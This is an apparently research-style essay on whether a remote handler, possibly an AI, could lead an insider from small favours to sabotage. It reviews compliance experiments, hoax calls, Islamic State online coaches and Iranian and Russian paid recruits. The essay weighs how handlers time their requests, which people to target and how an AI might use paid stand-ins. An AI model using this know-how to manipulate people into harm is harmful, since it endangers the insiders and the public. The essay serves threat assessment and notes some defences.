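A handler is normally one persona in continuous contact with the target, which can make a second request less likely to succeed. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied the delay between a small request and a larger one, and who made the second request. People who had agreed to the small request were more likely to accept the large one than a control group that had done no favour, if it came two days later or from somebody else. But they were less likely to accept than the control group when the same person asked again immediately.

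A handler who makes a large request immediately after a small one could do worse than one who makes only the large request. Waiting avoids this problem and is easy in a relationship that lasts for weeks. Dillard's meta-analysis found no overall relationship between the delay and how much the first request increased compliance with the second, so timing may matter mainly when the same person makes both requests in a row.

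Doing a small favour also affects people differently. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter urging aid for the homeless and telephoned a few days later about a food drive. Students with a clear and stable sense of who they were showed the usual effect, in which the small favour makes later agreement more likely. For those without one, it made later agreement less likely. If Burger and Guadagno are right, small favours may be a bad way to lead somebody who is lonely and unsure of who they are towards larger ones, even though such a person may well be easier to befriend.

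### When one of the acts is wrong

In the ordinary foot-in-the-door experiment, both requests are for something good, but a handler who wants sabotage has to move someone from favours to harm. Some evidence on this shift comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who found that in studies measuring bad behaviour, people behaved slightly worse after a good deed than people in the control groups (g = 0.25). Psychologists call this moral licensing. One theory is that people feel a good deed offsets a later bad one.

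Moral licensing would suit a handler better than the foot-in-the-door effect, because the target could go from helping to harming without any change in self-image, but the evidence for it is weak. In the best-known experiment, people who had been able to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring task. A large multi-site replication found the same effect at about a sixth of its original size, and a reanalysis of earlier meta-analyses suggested that the true average might be close to zero. The bad behaviour in these studies is also on the scale of cheating in a laboratory, which is much less serious than wrecking equipment.

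A handler might instead start by asking for a small bad deed. Ferguson and colleagues' second meta-analysis covered 132 results from 14,443 people who had performed, recalled or imagined a bad deed. It found no reliable tendency towards further bad behaviour under any conditions. In studies that measured good behaviour, people did more of it after a bad deed (g = 0.27), as though making amends.

This is probably the most direct laboratory evidence against the idea that a first small offence leads to worse ones. But the studies mostly show what people do when left to themselves, whereas a handler can act as a friend who explains why the first act was fine and the next one is necessary. People who want to make amends also want to help somebody, and they can be wrong about what helps.

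### Slippery slopes and steep cliffs

Experiments that let people do wrong repeatedly are less reassuring. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), David Welsh and colleagues gave people several rounds of tasks in which they could cheat for money. For some, the reward for cheating grew gradually, while others were suddenly offered a large one. Those whose reward grew gradually cheated more. The researchers explain this by moral disengagement, which means talking oneself out of feeling that an act is wrong. They argue that when each offence is only slightly worse than the last, it needs only a slightly bigger excuse. The effect was weaker when the researchers first put people in a cautious frame of mind, focused on duties and on avoiding mistakes.

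In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Nils Köbis and colleagues ran four experiments using a game in which players could gain an advantage by bribing an official. Severe bribery was more likely when players got the opportunity abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor bribery. The researchers kept the payoffs the same, so a bigger prize can't explain the difference. They called this route to corruption a steep cliff, in contrast to the slippery slope.

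Both results can be right. Cheating on a series of similar tasks easily becomes an unexamined habit, whereas a severe bribe is a single, memorable decision. People can call one bribe an exception, but they may notice a pattern if they have already paid smaller ones. If that explains the difference, sabotage looks more like the bribe, because it is a distinct event that a recruit has to decide on. A series of suspicious small tasks beforehand might put the recruit on guard.

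The espionage cases include both gradual and abrupt escalation. Gregg Bergersen's friend asked for unclassified reports before secret ones, while David Slater's contact was regularly asking for sensitive and classified information within about three months. Abrupt escalation is more troublesome for site security, because an officer who watches for a series of growing breaches could miss an employee whose first offence is the serious one.

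Neither set of experiments closely resembles a handler leading someone to commit sabotage. The participants who did wrong stood to gain money for themselves, the harm to anyone else was slight or fictional, and the opportunity came from the rules of a task rather than from someone they cared about. The experiments are good evidence that gradual exposure can either raise or lower the chance of serious wrongdoing, but they don't show which would happen if a handler used small favours to lead up to sabotaging a turbine.

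### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment is a different route to extreme behaviour. A person puts more into a failing course because of what they have already put in, and keeps going because stopping would mean accepting a loss.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive research money, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. All of them then heard that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students who had made the original choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9 million.

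Later research broadly supports Staw. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), in which David Sleesman and colleagues pooled this research, found that people are more likely to escalate when they have already spent money and when they were personally responsible for the first decision. The project itself, other people and the organisation also influence escalation, so the need to justify oneself is only part of the explanation.

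This describes romance-baiting well. A victim who has paid $50,000 into a fake platform and is then told to pay a $5,000 fee to withdraw it is in much the same position as Staw's students. Paying the fee looks like a way to recover the $50,000, and walking away means admitting that it is gone. As far as the victim knows, each further payment also harms no one else.

Sabotage differs from the choice Staw's students faced in two ways. It harms other people, so the person being recruited faces a moral question that the students did not, and breaking something does not normally recover anything. A person who has spent six months in an online relationship may dread losing it, which could make refusing harder. But the natural way to protect the relationship is to put in more time, affection or money. Damaging a machine at work would help only if the handler had made it a condition for continuing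 the relationship or for getting something back. Callers in Russia have done the latter, by presenting arson as a way for victims to recover their stolen savings.

Someone who has broken the law for a handler, for example by passing on a secret document, can no longer walk away safely, because the handler could reveal it. This is closer to blackmail than to escalation of commitment, and the experiments above provide little evidence about it, since their participants had nothing comparable to fear from stopping. One fairly cheap precaution may be to let employees report an early mistake without losing their careers, so that a handler has less to hold over them.

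### Why the steps can't be added up

The experiments give no support for assuming that the effects of successive small favours multiply. Under that assumption, if one favour multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.7, ten in a row would multiply them by about 200, raising a 1% chance of agreeing to sabotage to 67%.

Most of these studies measured the effect of one small request on one large one. Some added an intermediate request and found a further rise in agreement, but that is still far fewer than ten steps. There is no reason to expect each step to add as much as the last. If someone already sees themselves as helpful after the first favour, the second has less effect on how they see themselves. At some point the next step is also a new kind of act, such as a crime rather than a harmless errand, and average results from charitable requests can't show how people would respond to it.

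Targets can also drop out at every step. If 90% of them accept each request, only about 35% remain after ten requests. A fraud gang with thousands of targets can tolerate that loss, but a handler with 30 possible insiders would be left with about ten, and some of the other 20 might have reported the approach.

Recruits who keep accepting tasks will tend to be those who were already most willing. In an experiment, researchers can assign the small request at random and so separate its effect from the character of the people who accept it, but nobody can do this with real recruits. If someone's tasks grew from spraying slogans to setting fires, the early tasks may have changed that person, or the handler may only have used them to learn whom to keep. The second explanation would still be bad for the public, but it would mean that gradual requests help handlers find willing people without making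 anyone more willing.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks that rose by 15 volts at a time, are perhaps the most famous supposed example of small steps leading to a harmful act. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, Grzyb and Doliński describe this as a possible "multiple foot-in-the-door", in which somebody who has just pressed one switch has little reason to refuse the next, almost identical one. Psychologists had long repeated this explanation, but Grzyb and Doliński add that nobody had yet demonstrated it empirically. They later tested it in two studies, published as *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), more than half a century after Milgram's first results.

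Researchers can do this kind of study remotely. Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, contacted 1,008 people through email lists and invited them to a humanitarian organisation's website, where some were asked to sign a petition before being asked to donate. To test sabotage properly, though, researchers would have to befriend people under false pretences for weeks and then ask them to damage something that mattered, and the participants would have to believe that the danger and the crime were real. Even if the damage were staged, those who agreed would have to live with having agreed. No ethical study has done this, and it's hard to see how one could.

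## Whether the person giving instructions must be present

No experiment has tested remote sabotage, but Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 come closer than most. The experimenter told people to do something that seemed plainly harmful, and in a few versions he left the building or the room.

### Orders by telephone

Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each participant played a teacher, while an actor played a learner strapped to a chair in the next room. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps of 15 to 450. The learner grunted at first, demanded to be let out at 150 volts, later screamed, and finally fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter sitting a few feet away used up to four set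 prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice". Milgram counted participants as obedient only if they went to 450 volts.

In the version Milgram used as a baseline for most later ones, 26 of 40 people obeyed to the end. In the telephone version, the experimenter explained the task in person, left the laboratory and gave the rest of his orders by phone. Only 9 of 40 (22.5%) obeyed to the end. Textbooks often print 20.5%, as Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions* does, but that looks like an old misprint. *The Obedience Experiments*, a chapter reviewing the research, prints 20.5% beside 9/40, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, confirmed the count of nine from Milgram's handwritten data sheets.

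With groups this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38% by telephone and from 50% to 78% in person. Those ranges don't overlap, so the experimenter's absence almost certainly mattered. When some participants refused the experimenter by phone, Milgram had him return to the room, and the experimenter could often get them to continue by making the same request in person.

When Milgram's experimenter gave orders by telephone, some participants only pretended to obey. Several gave weaker shocks than ordered without telling him, and a few assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Milgram had not seen this when the experimenter was in the room. At a distance, then, fewer people comply, and it is harder for a handler to tell who has. If someone falsely reports that a job is done, the handler may find out only when the expected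 damage does not occur.

In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram attributed much of the experimenter's power to awkwardness. Participants were afraid of seeming rude or arrogant, and they didn't want to hurt the experimenter's feelings by walking out. Disappointing someone is much easier over the phone. Months of friendship might help a remote handler restore some of that pressure, because most people care more about a friend's feelings than a stranger's. But Milgram's experimenter was a stranger in every version, so the experiments can't show how much a relationship would restore.

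In a lesser-known version that comes closer to instructions from a machine, the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. That is more than the nine who obeyed by telephone, but chance could easily explain the difference. Unlike a human caller or an AI, a recording can't answer an objection.

Haslam and his co-authors pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants. After they allowed for other features, the odds of full obedience were about a third as high when the experimenter was absent. Two of the four versions they counted as distant had an apparent fellow participant take over, so this result doesn't measure the effect of distance alone. Several other features mattered at least as much.

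| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 |
| Recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room as the participant | 16 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
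| Participant free to choose the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

The results in the lower half of the table bear on insiders. Someone who damages equipment at work may endanger people he eats lunch with, which resembles the version with friends and relatives. But people went along most readily when they did a harmless-looking part of the job and someone else did the harm. A handler who asks an insider only for a small contribution may therefore meet much less resistance than one who asks for the whole act.

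A modern experiment found a smaller effect of distance. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements of the rooms. Of the 80 people with the experimenter beside them, 69 followed every instruction, compared with 59 of the 80 with him in another room. This difference is barely statistically significant. For ethical reasons, the session stopped at 150 volts, the point at which Milgram's learner first demanded to be released, so the experiment did not test whether people would continue after that demand, when refusing was hardest to put off. Still, random assignment makes the comparison cleaner than Milgram's, because he ran his versions one after another. The results suggest that people will do fairly mild harm for someone who is out of sight.

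### Obedience or belief in a cause

Psychologists disagree about why Milgram's participants went on. Milgram thought that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants went on because they believed in the science and wanted to help the man who represented it. Their best evidence is that participants tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, and typically refused when he said they had no choice. If participants had simply been obeying, the order should have worked at least as well as the appeal to the experiment.

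Haslam and Reicher also found that people obeyed more in the versions that gave them more reason to identify with the experimenter. This evidence is weaker because Milgram never measured identification. Instead, as *Shock Treatment* explains, present-day observers read descriptions of each version and estimated how participants would have felt.

A third group of critics doubts that the experiments show as much as either side supposes. Lönnqvist (2026) uses archival work to argue in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that Milgram adjusted the procedure until most people complied and edited his film to play down resistance. Lönnqvist adds that many participants doubted the shocks were real, which the familiar story largely leaves out. Anyone who thought the learner was acting had no reason to stop. This is a serious objection to the 65% figure, but it weakens the comparison between instructions given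 in the room and by telephone less, since people in both versions could have had the same doubts.

If Haslam and Reicher are right, a remote handler's main difficulty is supplying a cause, and distance matters mostly because it makes a cause harder to believe in. Affection alone might not be enough. Milgram's experimenter could justify his requests by pointing to the university, the laboratory and the advancement of knowledge, whereas the invented lover in a romance fraud has only the relationship. Callers in Russia supply a cause by presenting arson as a service to the state. On this view, giving reasons would work better for any handler than giving orders.

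### Telephone orders to people at work

Milgram's telephone result would be more reassuring if other studies had not found people obeying a voice they had never heard before. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on hospital wards, which Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes in detail. A man claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. None of them had met him, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade taking such orders by phone. All but one of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. (It was a harmless placebo.)

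These nurses were insiders with authorised access, professional training and written rules that told them to refuse. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would not give the drug. If staff at a guarded site were asked how they would respond to a suspicious request, their answers would probably be just as unreliable.

But the nurses did not think they were agreeing to hurt anyone. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if a nurse refused. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a distant stranger can get an insider to commit sabotage unwittingly when the request looks like ordinary work, but it provides almost no evidence about how an insider would respond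 to a request they knew was meant to cause damage.

Even unwitting compliance proved unreliable. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose, and only 2 prepared to give it. The drug was Valium, which the nurses understood well, and they were free to consult colleagues. The caller also used the name of a real doctor they knew, though that should have made the order more persuasive. All three conditions differed from the earlier study, so the results can't show which made the difference. Both studies used the telephone, so it can't be the explanation.

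An engineer in a control room is generally more like the second group of nurses than the first, because he knows what the equipment does and has people nearby to ask. Worrying exceptions include a night shift with one person on duty, a contractor who doesn't know the system, and a site where staff routinely accept instructions from people they can't identify. Sites can fix the last problem cheaply by having staff call back on a known number.

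Hoax calls in the United States show how much a caller can get people to do when they have nobody else to consult. From the early 1990s to 2004, a caller posing as a police officer rang fast-food restaurants and shops, accused an employee of theft, and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search the employee. Police and reporters found about 70 such cases in some 30 states. In the worst known case, at a Kentucky restaurant in 2004, the abuse lasted for hours and escalated to sexual assault. It ended after a maintenance worker refused the caller's instructions, which led the manager to check the story.

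Those managers did serious harm, in person, to someone they knew, because a man they had never met told them to. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance protects people from manipulation. But nobody knows how many managers hung up. Most of them would have had no reason to report a strange call, so the 70 cases could be a large share of the attempts or a tiny one. The calls show that a voice on the phone is sometimes enough, but we can't tell from them how often.

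In several of these examples, the presence of other people seems to have mattered more than the presence of the person giving orders. Obedience fell to 4 in 40 when two companions dissented, even though Milgram's experimenter was still in the room. Nurses who could talk to each other mostly refused, and one sceptical employee ended compliance that had lasted for hours. This is encouraging for sites with a two-person rule, but a colleague can only help with a request that the target is willing to mention. Nurses ask each other about a strange dose because they think the request is legitimate, while someone who knows he is being asked to commit sabotage has good reason to keep quiet.

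### Islamic State's online coaches

Islamic State's attempts to direct attacks by message are the largest real-world test of remote instruction for violence. Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2017, counted 38 Islamic State-inspired plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight of which involved an online coach. They also found online coaches in six other cases, some of which involved helping people travel to join the group, for a total of 14 cases and 19 people.

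John Mueller's argument that there is a limit to what remote direction can achieve rests largely on these cases. In a 2017 article in CTC Sentinel, he examined seven of the American plots. The only people who died in them were some of the plotters. In five, the would-be attacker was also in touch with at least one FBI informant or undercover agent, and in one of those five the coach had introduced them.

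Most of the recruits in these cases were still going ahead when police stopped them. They failed mainly because of poor secrecy and a lack of skill rather than reluctance, and nothing in these cases suggests that better advice from an AI would make recruits more willing than they already were.

Even their willingness is hard to interpret, because the FBI often gave them the face-to-face company that their coach could not. Emanuel Lutchman, a mentally ill man in Rochester, New York, believed he belonged to a cell of four, but the other three worked for the FBI and gave him the $40 he needed for supplies. Another recruit met his supposed accomplice in person in Virginia. Nobody can say whether these men would have got as far with only a distant coach's encouragement.

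At least one person refused, a Minnesota man who had been debating with Islamic State members online. In 2014 two of the coaches asked him to carry out an attack in the United States. He didn't report them, and a court later convicted him of lying about the contact. Someone who refuses may still have reasons to hide the relationship, so a site that relies on these people to come forward will miss some of them.

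Europe's record is more worrying. Petter Nesser and colleagues, whose figures Mueller reports, found 38 well-documented plots with some link to Islamic State between 2014 and November 2016, coincidentally the same as the American total. They judged that 19 involved online instruction, including three with people who had fought abroad. Mueller could find only 13 plots in their appendix described as involving online instruction, and several of those were marked as only likely or possible.

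Some of the coached attackers killed people. Two teenagers murdered an elderly priest in northern France, and a man suspected of being under a coach's influence killed two people at a police officer's home near Paris. Amedy Coulibaly, who killed a policewoman and four hostages in January 2015, is also counted as a coached attacker, but he had belonged to a French jihadist network dating back to 2003 and probably needed little instruction from a stranger. Mueller accepts only the priest's murder as a case where coaching clearly played a substantial part.

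Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman (2017), in *ISIL's Virtual Planners*, read the same record very differently. They argue that constant private contact lets a planner build intimacy, answer a recruit's doubts and reproduce much of the social pressure of a physical cell, without exposing the planner to arrest. They describe a 23-year-old French woman who wrote farewell letters on a planner's orders, but then no longer wanted to carry out the attack he had in mind, in which police would kill her. He kept her involved by putting her in touch with two women preparing a different attack in Paris. That plot also failed, although one of the group stabbed a police officer during the arrests.

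This is the best reply to the argument that a single shocking request ruins a remote relationship, but it depends on the planner having another task to offer. A handler who needs one act at one chokepoint can't offer a reluctant insider a different task, except perhaps a smaller part in the same one.

Gartenstein-Ross and Blackman concede that recruits without in-person training often can't carry out their instructions well, but answer that Islamic State had moved to attacks that need almost no training. That is a fair account of murder in a public place, but not of attacks on guarded sites. The three attacks that caused the vast majority of terrorist deaths in Europe in those years also fit Mueller's view better. Islamic State had trained and sent the attackers in two of them, and in the third, in Nice, no evidence of contact with terrorists abroad had emerged when he wrote.

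These coaches came closest to a guarded target in a 2017 plot against an airliner leaving Sydney. An Islamic State commander in Syria recruited his own brothers in Australia and put them in touch with a coach, so the trust came from family ties and only the instruction was remote. The plotters abandoned the attempt at the airport, possibly because the luggage was too heavy. Australian police later built a replica of the device, and airport screening detected it every time.

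### Guarded sites and face-to-face meetings

Rodney Wilkinson is the clearest example of an insider who moved from handing over information to sabotage. He had worked at Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town, while it was under construction. Wilkinson opposed apartheid, and he took plans of the site to the African National Congress (ANC) in Zimbabwe. The ANC studied them and asked him to go back and plant bombs. He got another job at the plant and met his handler several times in Swaziland. In December 1982, four bombs exploded at Koeberg. The plant had not yet started operating and nobody was killed, but the damage delayed its opening by an estimated 18 months.

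Wilkinson's case only superficially resembles a foot-in-the-door case, because he had approached the ANC and presumably expected it to use the plans for an attack. The second request changed who would carry out the attack but not its purpose. He already had the cause that a romance persona would have to invent, so his case provides little evidence about whether someone could be courted into the same act.

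The meetings let the ANC question Wilkinson and watch how he answered, which mattered because a stranger offering plans of a nuclear plant could easily have been a police agent. Wilkinson could judge whether the people asking him to risk his life were serious. The ANC could also prepare and supply him, and agree with him on how to avoid casualties and get out of the country. Video calls might now do part of this, particularly reassuring each side about the other, but they can't deliver supplies and are a poor way to supervise practice at an unfamiliar physical task.

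Israel's operations in Iran in June 2025 involved similar preparation on a larger scale. Sarah Boches and Matthew Levitt draw partly on this war when they contrast Israel's carefully vetted recruits with Iran's online ones. Israeli officials later told journalists that the agents who attacked air defences from inside Iran included Iranians whom Israel had recruited and trained in person, outside the country. These accounts come from the side that ran the operation and had strong reason to advertise it. They also describe people trained to attack a site from outside, which is a different task from damaging it as an employee.

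Neither case shows that meetings are necessary. States and armed movements train people in person when they can, so successful sabotage will tend to involve meetings even if some of it could have succeeded without them. An insider who knowingly damaged a guarded site for a handler he knew only online would be strong evidence against a need for meetings, but the public record contains no clear example.

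An AI without a body might pay a person to attend the meetings in its place. Fraud gangs already change the worker behind a persona without losing the victim, so an insider who trusted the AI might also trust its stand-in. But the stand-in would have to know enough to be useful, and could then refuse to continue, blackmail the handler or talk to the police. Recruiting the stand-in remotely also raises the same difficulties as recruiting the insider, and the AI would face them before the insider had done anything.

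## How far the paid online recruits of Iran and Russia went

Iran and Russia have both hired strangers over the internet to spy, vandalise and start fires. Their handlers seldom try to befriend recruits. They offer money, often pay little of it, and may ask for violence within days. These cases are therefore a poor test of whether a slowly built friendship can lead someone to commit sabotage. But unlike the records of fraud and espionage, they include a fair number of people whom a distant handler plainly asked to destroy something.

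### Two Air Force technicians

On 23 April 2026, Israeli military prosecutors indicted two conscripts who worked as F-15 technicians at Tel Nof, an air base in central Israel. Ynet gives the fullest account of the indictment, which is the prosecution's version of events.

In February 2025 a stranger offered one of the technicians $500 for proof that he was a soldier. The same day the technician photographed an aircraft in a hangar and sent the pictures, but the money didn't arrive. When he complained, the handler asked what monthly salary he wanted, and he named $1,300. He received $47, which was enough for him to tell a second technician about the easy money and recruit him.

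Much of what followed was haggling and petty cheating. The handler asked for film of supermarket prices, and the two soldiers filmed a product in the base shop. When he asked for a picture of a particular weapon, the first technician sent one from the internet, which the handler recognised as a fake. The technician later photographed a real one while on duty. He also sent pictures of a control tower and of other soldiers' living quarters, along with restricted training material about a system in a two-seat aircraft, but the training material did not impress the handler.

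By 16 February the handler had said that he worked for Iranian intelligence. He then told the technician to choose between setting fire to a car or bus and doing "significant intelligence work", and the technician chose the intelligence work. Later the handler showed him a photograph of the Air Force's commander and asked him to harm the commander. The technician answered that he would "look into it and try" if he was paid first, but Ynet reports no attempt.

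The handler also wanted him to disrupt aircraft taking off on operational missions. The technician refused and asked for simpler paid jobs. Around May 2025 the handler lost patience, accused him of being a policeman and broke off contact. The technician tried to win him back with a picture of a weapon. The handler told him to use it in an attack, but he refused for fear of being caught. The technician then searched online for other Iranian agents and asked the second technician to help him find one.

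This is the closest known case to an insider who gave a remote handler information but balked at sabotage. The technician's exchange with this handler lasted about three months, roughly as long as David Slater's with his supposed girlfriend in Ukraine, and both men handed over military information. Unlike Slater's contact, the technician's handler later asked for disruption, so we know how the technician answered.

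His reasons for refusing are less clear. He also refused to film himself burning a photograph of the prime minister, and asked for "something less extreme". Burning a picture would have hurt nobody, whereas the material he did send contributed to a charge of aiding the enemy in wartime, which can mean life in prison. So he was not simply avoiding the tasks with the heaviest penalties. He may have minded being recognisable on film, or photographing his own base may have seemed minor because he was there every day.

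He may also have refused because he was unable to do what the handler asked. He had enlisted only in July 2024, and Ynet doesn't report how he was supposed to stop an aircraft from taking off.

The two soldiers said under interrogation that they had refused weapons tasks, according to a joint statement by the security services that Fabian quotes in *Two IAF technicians charged with spying for Iran*. The refusal to disrupt takeoffs is somewhat better supported than this claim, because it appears in the prosecutors' narrative and they had no reason to make the defendant look better. But the technician and his handler had switched to self-deleting messages, so the prosecutors may also have relied partly on his account.

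One refusal is also weak evidence of how often insiders refuse. Even if nine in ten would agree to such a request, this technician could be one of those who wouldn't.

The second technician's recruitment is a concern for sites that rely on a two-person rule. The earlier estimates of a handler's chance of recruiting two insiders assumed that each decides independently. In this case, the first recruit brought in the second, a colleague with the same job at the same base, by showing him proof of payment. If every willing insider could bring in a willing colleague, the rule would make the handler's job no harder. That is an extreme assumption, and the second technician joined to earn money from photographs. There is no sign that he would have helped to disrupt a flight.

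APA's *Israel to charge two Air Force technicians with spying for Iran* (2026), citing the Israeli broadcaster KAN, says investigators suspected eight more soldiers at the base of knowing about the contact and failing to report it. If they are right, a site can't assume that someone will report such a contact just because several people know about it.

### What other Israeli recruits accepted and refused

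Elimelech Stern, a yeshiva student in his early twenties from Beit Shemesh, spent most of June 2024 taking jobs from a profile called "Anna Elena". He had a wife, two small children and no criminal record. According to Ynet's *Beit Shemesh yeshiva student who spied for Iran sentenced to three years*, the handler asked him to hang posters, hide cash, deliver threatening packages, break car windows, burn vehicles and set a forest on fire. Stern hired two other Israelis to do some of the work. While preparing a package meant to contain a knife and a severed doll's head, he said he was worried he could go to prison for it.

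When the security services announced the case, they said that Stern had agreed to everything except murder and forest arson, The Jerusalem Post reported. The court that sentenced him to three years in February 2026 found that he had been willing to do some of the more severe tasks and dropped them only because he couldn't carry them out, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper doesn't name those tasks, so they may have been the packages rather than the arson, and both accounts could be true. But given the ruling, not every task left undone should be counted as a refusal. Stern's failure to find a sheep's head for one delivery, for example, was not a refusal.

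Other recruits stopped at different points. One filmed a scientist's car but would not attach a tracker to it. The table gives more cases, mostly from Crissy's *Spies among us*, which surveys the 35 cases that Israel had made public by December 2025. The cases in the table are allegations, except for Stern's.

| Recruit | Did or agreed to do | Refused or left undone |
|---|---|---|
| First Tel Nof technician | Photographed his base and sent restricted material | Burning vehicles, disrupting takeoffs, attacking with a weapon |
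| Elimelech Stern | Took on posters, hidden cash and threatening packages | Murder and setting a forest on fire |
| Boy of 13 from Tel Aviv | Sprayed graffiti | Photographing an air defence system |
| Couple indicted in December 2026 | Watched and filmed a researcher's building | Photographing a balloon at a military base |
| Reservist from Holon | Photographed bases and burned army uniforms | Killing his commander; no attempt reported |
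| Man from Ramat Gan | Burned vehicles, agreed to kill and looked for weapons | Nothing reported |

If there is a limit to what recruits will do, it differs from person to person. The boy was willing to spray a wall but did not photograph a missile battery. The technician would not burn a car, but photographed almost anything. The man from Ramat Gan, who was accused of arson, had apparently reached no limit by the time police arrested him. Prosecutors also accused another recruit, Alexander Granovsky, of setting a vehicle on fire, and he received thirteen and a half years in a plea bargain that also covered spying.

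All of the fires Crissy described were at unguarded places, where anyone could have set them, so only the cases involving insiders can show whether recruits would do the same at work. By a rough count, six of Crissy's 35 cases involve somebody whose own job or military service gave them access to a protected site, and in a seventh a man exploited his partner's access. One insider, a reservist who received $2,500, was accused of filming the Iron Dome air defence system. Another, an instrumentation engineer at a chemical company, allegedly approached Iran himself and offered to sell information, claiming he could get into a nuclear research centre.

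Several of these people could presumably have done real damage, but Crissy mentions no request that any of them damage the place they had access to. A contractor at the military headquarters in Tel Aviv is accused of photographing the area near a former prime minister's home, a job his access did not help him do. Reports outside Crissy's survey follow the same pattern. *3 IDF soldiers and a civilian charged with spying for Iran* (i24NEWS) describes trainees at an Air Force technical school who allegedly photographed the premises. *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran* (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026) describes a defendant whose handler asked him to recruit another soldier.

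The espionage record could not show whether insiders refuse to commit sabotage or are rarely asked to. In Israel, handlers seem to have rarely asked. The first Tel Nof technician is the only insider in these reports whom a handler told to disrupt the work of the site itself.

### How many went on, and how many broke off

The Washington Institute counted 39 Iranian plots in Israel between 2013 and 2025. Israeli recruits, more than 45 people in all, were involved in 31 of them, and handlers had paid recruits in at least 20 of those 31. Recruits had sprayed graffiti and lit fires, but Iran's efforts had not produced a successful assassination or targeted attack.

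The campaign has grown considerably since then. Police told the Jerusalem Post in February 2026 that they had brought about 40 indictments involving some 70 people since October 2023. Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026) reported more than 60 indictments by July. Shalev (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site Mako, counts nearly 100 arrests in two years but only eight people sentenced by October. These totals measure different things and can't be added to the Institute's. None of the 35 cases in Crissy's survey includes a completed killing either, so the Institute's main finding seems to have held until at least the end of 2025.

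Few cases have been decided, so most of what is known about individual refusals comes from charge sheets and police statements. Reports also disagree about how much the recruits understood. The Washington Institute found that recruits in 25 of the 31 plots it examined knew or at least suspected they were working for Iran. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz, describes most of at least 70 suspects as clueless people who believed they had found real jobs. It also says that none had access to classified information, which contradicts the charges against the Iron Dome reservist.

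Both descriptions of what recruits understood could be partly right, because people can avoid finding out whom they work for. The judge in his case concluded that Stern had suspected a foreign state was behind the profile and "preferred to turn a blind eye". Defendants also have good reason to remember themselves as naive. Avoiding the question of whom the work serves gives a recruit some protection against guilt, but that protection weakens when the handler asks for a fire, because the request itself shows that the work is hostile.

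Most people who hear from a hostile handler never get that far. In July 2019 Israel announced that it had uncovered a network, run from Syria under Iranian guidance, that approached Israelis through fake Facebook profiles. According to the Israel Security Agency's *Iranian efforts to recruit extensive network of agents uncovered* (2019), the "decisive majority" of those approached suspected a hostile source, refused to cooperate and broke off contact.

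The statement gives no figures, and a security service has an interest in reassuring the public and discouraging the enemy. It is still useful because it is one of the few official comments on people who refused. They left because of who seemed to be asking, and the agency doesn't say how many had been asked to commit violence by then. The people who later appear in indictments are therefore unusual, because they stayed when most would have left. Some of them still refused to commit arson or murder, which is better evidence of a limit on how far recruits will go than the same refusal from an average person would be.

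### Russia's recruits in Europe

Recruits in Russia's campaign have done far more damage. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of the campaign. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 perpetrators. Around 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence.

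Many of the incidents involved posters, graffiti or severed pigs' heads left outside mosques rather than sabotage. But paid strangers have sometimes caused serious destruction. One group burned down a London warehouse that stored military equipment for Ukraine. In November 2025, three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. Iran's recruits in Israel have done nothing on this scale.

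Money was the main motive. ICCT found that even perpetrators who sympathised with the Kremlin were, with one exception, also working for pay. Handlers often began with a small sum for a simple task, then offered more money for more serious tasks, in some cases involving major arson or explosives.

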